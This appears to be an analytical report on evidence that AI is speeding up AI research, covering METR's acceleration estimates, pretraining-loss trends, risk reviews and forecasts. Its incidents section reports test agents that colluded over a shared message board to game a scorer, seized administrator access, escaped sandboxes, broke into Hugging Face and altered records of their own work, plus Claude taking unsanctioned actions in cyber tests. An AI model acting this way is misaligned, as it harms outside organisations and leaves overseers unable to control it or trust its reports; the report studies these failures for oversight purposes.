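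Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on these fixes, so they were worth less to the company than four years of its most important work.

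Both companies rely on AI to grade much of this work. OpenAI's September success rates come from an automated classifier and exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. At Anthropic, a Claude model judges whether a Claude session succeeded, and the judge may miss the same faults as the model being judged. METR found that human maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

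The number of experiments depends on computing power as well as agents. OpenAI cautions that its available computing power has grown significantly since 2025, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents. Outside events can also affect the numbers. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training in July for security reasons.

The remaining human work then limits the whole process. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that its staff now have far more ideas and new tools than they can pursue. Claude also reviews every proposed change, which relieves some of the pressure. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents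 on the company's website. That makes it a valuable extra check, but a company that relied on it alone would have missed the rest.

Anthropic answers the bottleneck argument by saying that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Each researcher can therefore direct much more work, even if Claude never learns to choose good research questions. This is a reasonable case for faster progress, but how much faster depends on how many of the additional experiments are worth running, which none of these activity figures measures.

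### A doubled pace at Anthropic

Capability indexes come closer to measuring results because they measure the models themselves. OpenAI's November report includes one for its own models, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a survey of researchers' views on AI use. The survey can capture things that logs don't record, such as whether a completed task was worth doing, but it has the same weakness as the Anthropic poll.

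The most detailed study of such an index is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, staffing and computing power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main calculation. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

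Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable analyses of the data put the pace anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

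Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The attribution matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company already has. The estimate of 1.9 is close to the threshold and its range is wide, so the data are compatible with either view.

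### The sceptics' reading

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist explains the doubling differently. Progress at the frontier of the ECI also became about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI, which had begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Nobody credited coding agents for that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. The pace of progress in Anthropic's models didn't roughly double until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, and Anthropic's may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later.

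Epoch AI supports part of this account. In April 2026 it reported that three of four capability measures had accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, had not. If reasoning training caused one doubling, it could have caused another.

METR allows for other causes, and it thinks they mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. A one-off gain from reasoning training should leave Anthropic improving at a steady, faster rate, while a strengthening feedback loop should make the rate keep rising and eventually cause a second acceleration at OpenAI. A year of data on a noisy index is probably too little to distinguish the two explanations.

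Even if METR is right about the cause, the effect on the growth models is limited. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had thought, but the second only slightly stronger. A twofold speed-up without faster compute growth is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against the view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

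Davidson also argues that the evidence still matters if AI labour did not cause the speedup. If progress has doubled for another reason, either some other input grew faster or research now yields more per unit of effort. A higher yield would strengthen the third link, but it may not last if reasoning training was a single discovery.

### What pretraining loss measures

Benchmarks run out of hard questions, and agents can cheat on them. Pretraining loss avoids both problems. During pretraining, the main training run, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. To measure its loss, a developer gives it text that it has not trained on and records the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

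loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N) / N

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, about 1.03. A perfect predictor would score 0. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that developers also call this number log-perplexity.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for tracking base models' loss. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other training methods only harness the intelligence that a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of data. His post of 22 November gives the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out code from the company's codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The last column of the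 table in this report converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

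The differences in loss look small, but they apply to every token, and a long program or proof has thousands of tokens. However, nobody has a formula that predicts particular abilities from a given loss. OpenAI could link a loss of 0.76 to mathematical discoveries only after a model had made them.

Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published METR's analysis of OpenAI's data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted the released models' losses by date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The drop from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years at the earlier rate and would take about one year at the later rate.

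The sevenfold ratio is so large partly because OpenAI's pretraining improved little before 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the full period of nearly four years, loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, or about 0.06 a year. The recent rate is roughly two and a half times that average, which is still a striking acceleration.

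### Other causes of the fall in loss

The LessWrong user gw thinks that ordinary human research could explain the drop (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply the research it had saved up and the computing power it had been unable to use. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind the mathematical results, long enough for a training run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is certain, only that any alternative has to be better than it.

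The timing supports gw's account of how the fall in loss began. OpenAI reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and that agents did not run for more hours than people worked until at least June. The break in the trend came in February, so staff must have done much of the research behind those models in 2025. Agents could have contributed more to the later models. If the backlog was the main cause, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used it up.

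More computing power would also lower the loss. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not the compute used to train each model, and Raschka would like to see the same data plotted against compute. That plot would separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods, but it wouldn't show whether people or agents had found the methods.

Better training data may be just as important. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. They used little compute and simple benchmarks, so the proportions may differ at OpenAI. But OpenAI measures loss only on its own code, and adding code to the training data would probably lower that loss even if the model improved less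 at everything else.

Some of the pattern could come from how loss was measured. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose a file has 100 tokens and a model's average loss on it is 0.90. If a new tokenizer divides the file into 90 longer tokens, an equally good model will have an average loss of 1.00, because each token contains more text to predict. Don't Worry About the Vase warns that OpenAI may not have corrected for this change. If it didn't, the models after GPT-4 were better than they look, and a correction would make the earlier trend steeper and the break in 2026 less sharp. Toby Ord also suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that it measured loss on a small amount of text.

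### What loss leaves out

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) presents Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) illustrates how much this can matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively.

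Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among reasoning models whose base models had equal loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the same is true of the leading companies, but if it is, about half of their progress would not show up in loss.

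The loss of OpenAI's models has broken sharply from its earlier trend, but their scores on capability indexes have not. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with a much better base could score only slightly higher if it made poorer use of a long chain of reasoning. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports. Until someone explains the gap, the sevenfold figure is good evidence about OpenAI's pretraining but weaker evidence about how quickly its finished systems are improving.

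### Indicators that would separate the causes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies and outside groups track a wider set of indicators to show how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work.

One indicator is the capital share of research spending, the proportion that goes to machines instead of people. If a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $3 billion on computing, the share is 75%. A rise to 90% could mean that agents are replacing researchers, or only that experiments have become bigger. Measuring the compute for agents and experiments separately would distinguish these explanations, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the compute used to run agents. OpenAI's November report begins to fill this gap by comparing agent use with the cost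 of human labour.

OpenAI's report also covers another indicator, how researchers divide their time. If agents take over coding and staff spend the saved hours reviewing code, the bottleneck has moved to review. If staff also spend less time reviewing and choosing experiments, while the models keep improving at least as fast, automation has reached the work that currently limits the self-improvement loop. Companies could collect this information without revealing research secrets, and it would be harder to misread than a count of lines of code.

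The proposal also includes a count of the times AI systems subvert the research process, for instance by tampering with an evaluation or disabling a monitor. This count needs the most care, because a company that looks harder will find more cases. A low number is reassuring only if the company also reports how much of its agents' work it monitors and how often the monitors catch violations that testers plant.

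## Incidents and outside reviews

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report on the incident from OpenAI and a 91-page independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them.

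### Agents that acted on their own assessment

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software and bring back a secret string as proof. OpenAI switched off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another. By mistake, some agents got tasks that had no legitimate solution. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), these agents were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other through a shared internal service.

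About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours, the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They avoided relying on it because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, and they then spent days trying to defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built the check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

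Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation for Redwood, writes in a summary of the same title that agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access that others could share. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assignment.

The agents also experimented with the records of their own work. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, the agent had made the record misrepresent what it had done. These were all small trials, and METR and Redwood saw no agent successfully change the original transcripts afterward. Agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. But assessors learn what a model did by reading its transcripts, so a model that can falsify them can undermine any assessment that relies on them.

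A single agent's score would also have understated what the group could do. One agent acted as coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

The investigation was limited because three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. METR says it knew while editing that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

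### The decisions that came before

The agents' behaviour had given OpenAI several warnings. According to OpenAI's technical report, the first message board appeared in May, when agents in training used it to ask each other for missing files. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

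A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the shared service. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. The responders took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet through another route.

Resuming the tests made sense if the danger was a particular set of weaknesses. But the managers responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the message board mattered, so the repairs did not change the agents' tendency to look for such routes. The model that did most of the damage had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. That may have taught it to look for them, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

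This model was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, so a pre-release assessment would not have covered it. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but they were not running in the tests.

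OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face announced a security breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until 20 July, after an alert about its own systems.

That alert concerned a related event on 19 July, when agents under test gained control of machines in OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes two runs. In one, agents broke out of the environment meant to contain them and reached connected systems. In the other, agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. The agents in these runs used a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Testers who examined that model and its scaffold in a clean environment could have missed the risk, because part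 of what made the agents dangerous was already in a shared store. METR and Redwood did not investigate this event because it was outside their scope, so the evidence comes from OpenAI alone.

### OpenAI's pause and the new judgement on Astra

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs agents' code during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. Other research continued, some of it under stronger controls.

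*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability. OpenAI's researchers were already training Astra and running experiments on it, and the company required them to move this work to more secure environments. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. On 18 August, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

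OpenAI released Astra in September. An assessment at release would have been too late to affect which computers the model could reach during development. Even the August judgement came after researchers had worked with Astra under weaker restrictions.

OpenAI had also monitored less than the new judgement required, concentrating on the work it considered riskiest and not covering every run in which a model used tools. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

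OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after 7 August. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. For every 100 units of computing power Astra had before, it lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. If 50 units was a 17.2% increase, the other models already had about 290. Astra's share of the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed therefore fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total computing power for those workloads fell by about 2%.

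The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the offset as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. The restriction may have worked well at keeping Astra in secure environments, since moving computing power elsewhere does not weaken that protection. It did much less to slow research, because researchers could carry on with other models, and what they learned might still help to build the next one.

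By September, OpenAI judged Astra to be better aligned than Sol, which had taken part in the July attack. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report argued that, as of mid-July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

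They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic also starts its own argument with capability, claiming first that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It thinks it very unlikely that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour without anyone knowing. But if a model were misaligned in this way, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the models being unable to do much harm covertly, and Anthropic lists as one of its limitations that capabilities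 could change suddenly with scale.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 2% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises 25-fold to 1.25%, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned. To bring the risk back to 0.05%, the safeguards would have to fail only 2% of the time. They might instead fail more often than before, because a more capable model would probably be better at evading them.

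METR had relied on models' limited capability before. Its agreement with Anthropic in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rested partly on what Claude Opus 4 could not do. Its review of the February 2026 report reached a similar conclusion about automated research. Such claims stop being true as models improve, as the CodeBot case illustrated. The Hugging Face incident adds a complication, because a claim about what one model can do may not hold for hundreds of copies working together.

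Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. METR had much greater access for its November assessment of research acceleration. However, readers could check less of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted details that it said could help other developers move faster.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may mean only that training taught the model to game them. Cotra thinks it is hard to say confidently how large the risk could be even a few months ahead. If that is right, an outside reviewer can disagree with a company's reasoning, as METR did, but can't offer a reliable estimate instead.

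### How often this happens, and why

The published cases give very different impressions of how common such failures are. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) in one of AISI's cyber tests. But when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases of Claude gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, it found only four, or about one in 120 million.

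Neither figure measures how often models fail in ordinary work. AISI's figure comes from one difficult hacking challenge in which the model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's search covered many kinds of transcript, including tasks unrelated to hacking that probably offered little opportunity for a break-in. The search may also have missed cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set that contained one of the four incidents. In the larger search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged.

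The circumstances also differed. In Anthropic's four cases, Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, so it could have mistaken real systems for simulated ones. The attack on Hugging Face was much harder to excuse, because the agents had identified it as out of scope.

The 700 agents at Hugging Face count as one case for estimating how often a test goes this badly wrong. They read the same board and took assignments from each other, so their decisions were not independent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. But a list of known incidents leaves out those that nobody noticed and the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

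The evidence that self-improvement caused any of this is weak. OpenAI's explanation centres on reward hacking, training for persistence, and communication between agents. Its staff chose to train the prototype for persistence and collaboration, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, not to build a successor. Earlier agents passed some of the means, and perhaps some of the habits, to later ones through the shared store and possibly through training, but that could also happen in a company where people did all the research. Investigators would need to compare similar models built with more and with less help from agents to find out whether automating research makes such failures more likely.

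## Interviews, surveys and forecasts

Nobody can yet measure how long the doubled pace at Anthropic will last, or whether it will spread to other companies. Much of the evidence on such questions consists of what informed people expect.

### What researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven participants came through a search for papers on the subject, eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through referrals and through contacts from MATS, an AI safety training programme that also funded the study. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics, including five PhD students. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

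Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The usual reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other risk arrive sooner or grow larger.

Some participants worried about the risk without believing in an intelligence explosion. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas was easy and that the hard part was telling good ones from bad, which fits models' later near-random scores on TASTE, the test of research judgement.

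Seventeen participants described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of a project, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about when and how fast this would happen, and there is no average date because the standard questions didn't ask for one. One company researcher planned on time horizons doubling every four months and expected a 40-hour horizon after about five more doublings, around spring 2027.

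Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Company staff said they discussed the subject regularly, with their leaders' encouragement, while one academic said people who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

Both groups have reasons to be biased. Company staff see unreleased models and remember which objections turned out to be wrong, but believers are more likely to join such companies, which also have investors to impress. Academics have less to gain from hype, but they work in a culture that rewards criticism and see less of the evidence.

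The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be taken to represent AI researchers in general, because 157 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited did not take part. If half of the 182 were worried about automated research, and 20 of those 91 accepted but only 5 of the other 91 did, the interviews would give the same result. The counts are also uncertain. Field and colleagues used Claude to classify participants' positions for their charts, and one author alone developed the themes. They report in their abstract that 17 of 25 participants expected companies increasingly to reserve such systems for internal use, but in their results section that half of the 20 who gave a clear answer did.

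A bigger sample would reduce some of these problems, but two earlier interview studies on automated AI research were even smaller, with eight and five participants. Interviews are better at showing why people disagree than how many hold each view.

### Why the same evidence fits opposite views

CSET held a workshop in July 2025 with staff from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to systems far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still behind people in some important areas. The two groups often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently.

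In what CSET calls the "explosion" picture, AI does a growing share of the research and each gain speeds up the next. The "fizzle" picture starts the same way, but the research yields too little to keep the process going, as when r is below 1 in the growth models. In a third picture, based on Amdahl's law from computing, the work that isn't automated limits the speed of research, like the unautomated 20% of the project in the earlier example. In the "expanding pie" picture, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research may go very fast with people still central to it.

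People in either group can explain away evidence against their view. In 2025, models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that developers would soon fix. The growing share of automated tasks is also ambiguous. It may speed up the automation of everything else, or developers may be running out of tasks that are easy to specify and check.

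Such evidence settles little because it is almost as likely under one view as under the other. Suppose the chance that agents will write most of a company's code by 2026 is 80% under the fast view and 70% under the slow view. If it happens, someone who thought the two views equally likely should raise the probability of the fast view only from 50% to 53%. An outcome with a 60% chance under the fast view and 10% under the slow view would raise it to 86%. Few forecasters have named outcomes like this in advance, which they would need to do to test the two views.

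CSET suggests watching how quickly AI progresses from engineering to experiments, then to ideas, and finally to strategy, but evidence about strategy may appear only shortly before full automation. Despite their differences, participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that it justified preparing now.

### Months-long projects by mid-2028

Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate from METR's 50% time horizon that AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They say the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

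This estimate starts from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, because METR has no robust figure for the later GPT-5.6 Sol. A three-month project takes one person about 500 working hours, or 42 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 5.4 times to reach that length. That would take about 16 months if it doubles every three months, and about 38 months if it doubles every seven.

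| Doubling time | One-month projects | Three-month projects | Six-month projects | Horizon in June 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | January 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 | about 4 years of work |
| 4 months | May 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 | about 9 months of work |
| 7 months | April 2028 | March 2029 | October 2029 | about 5 weeks of work |

At the fastest rate, AI systems would be able to complete three-month projects a year before mid-2028, the date Chan and colleagues give, so their date allows for some slowdown. At the slowest rate, their date is about nine months too early.

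Requiring success on 80% of tasks instead of half also makes the projected date later. By that standard, the horizon was only about three hours in April 2026. From there, it would reach three-month projects in February 2028 if it doubled every three months, and in the second half of 2030 if it doubled every seven months.

The time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer for software work that is easy and cheap to check, but two or three times shorter for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. A horizon three times shorter reaches a given length about five months later at the fast rate and eleven months later at the slow one.

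Nobody knows which rate will hold. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. Growth could also speed up if each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises a more complex model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, because changing this one assumption could move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model's date of about 2032, estimated in February 2026, is several years later than Chan and colleagues' date for a less demanding milestone.

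### A company's target

OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. CSET cited this target in January 2026, and OpenAI repeated the same date in September, when it announced that it had its research intern.

It is a goal, though, and OpenAI attaches no probability to it. A company can reasonably set a target it expects to miss, and OpenAI will also judge whether its own system qualifies. The target and the mid-2028 extrapolation are not fully independent, because OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki is one of Chan's co-authors. Anthropic, by contrast, has predicted that powerful AI will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction but calls it unlikely to come true.

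### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

In the best-known dated forecast, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a month-by-month story of how AI might go from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 was their most likely single year, and that their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), co-author Lifland described a trade-off between plausibility and detail, since every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

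The group has since revised its dates for AI milestones several times. It defines these milestones by what a company would choose to do. An AI system counts as an "automated coder" if the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It counts as a "superhuman AI researcher" if the company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

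| Forecast made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 (whole group) |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mostly to faster growth in time horizons. Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

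By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a different measure, because they couldn't say what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they take how many times faster AI makes software engineers, subtract 1, and assume that the result grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers 2 times as fast at the time, that the speed-up minus 1 would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

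The weakest part of the forecast is its estimate of the present speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 4 times, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. METR's trial with outside developers suggests a figure closer to 1.2 times, which would give May 2029, although METR thinks 1.2 is too low. Lifland's own forecast reflects the uncertainty better than any single date, because it gives a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance of none before October 2070.

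### What changed in November

The whole group revised their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the 1.7-fold speed-up attributed to AI is about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. All these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

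Several methods give dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from the forecasters' own model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate. The latest comes from extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on data about one company.

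Much also depends on the 1.7 figure. If the total speed-up were 1.4, METR's lower estimate, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.3, which would have surprised forecasters much less. METR says that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations.

Before November, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by then. A result that unexpected could mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 20% if it were not. The report should then raise a 4% probability to only about 14%. Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate much further. They say that other evidence also influenced them, but that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

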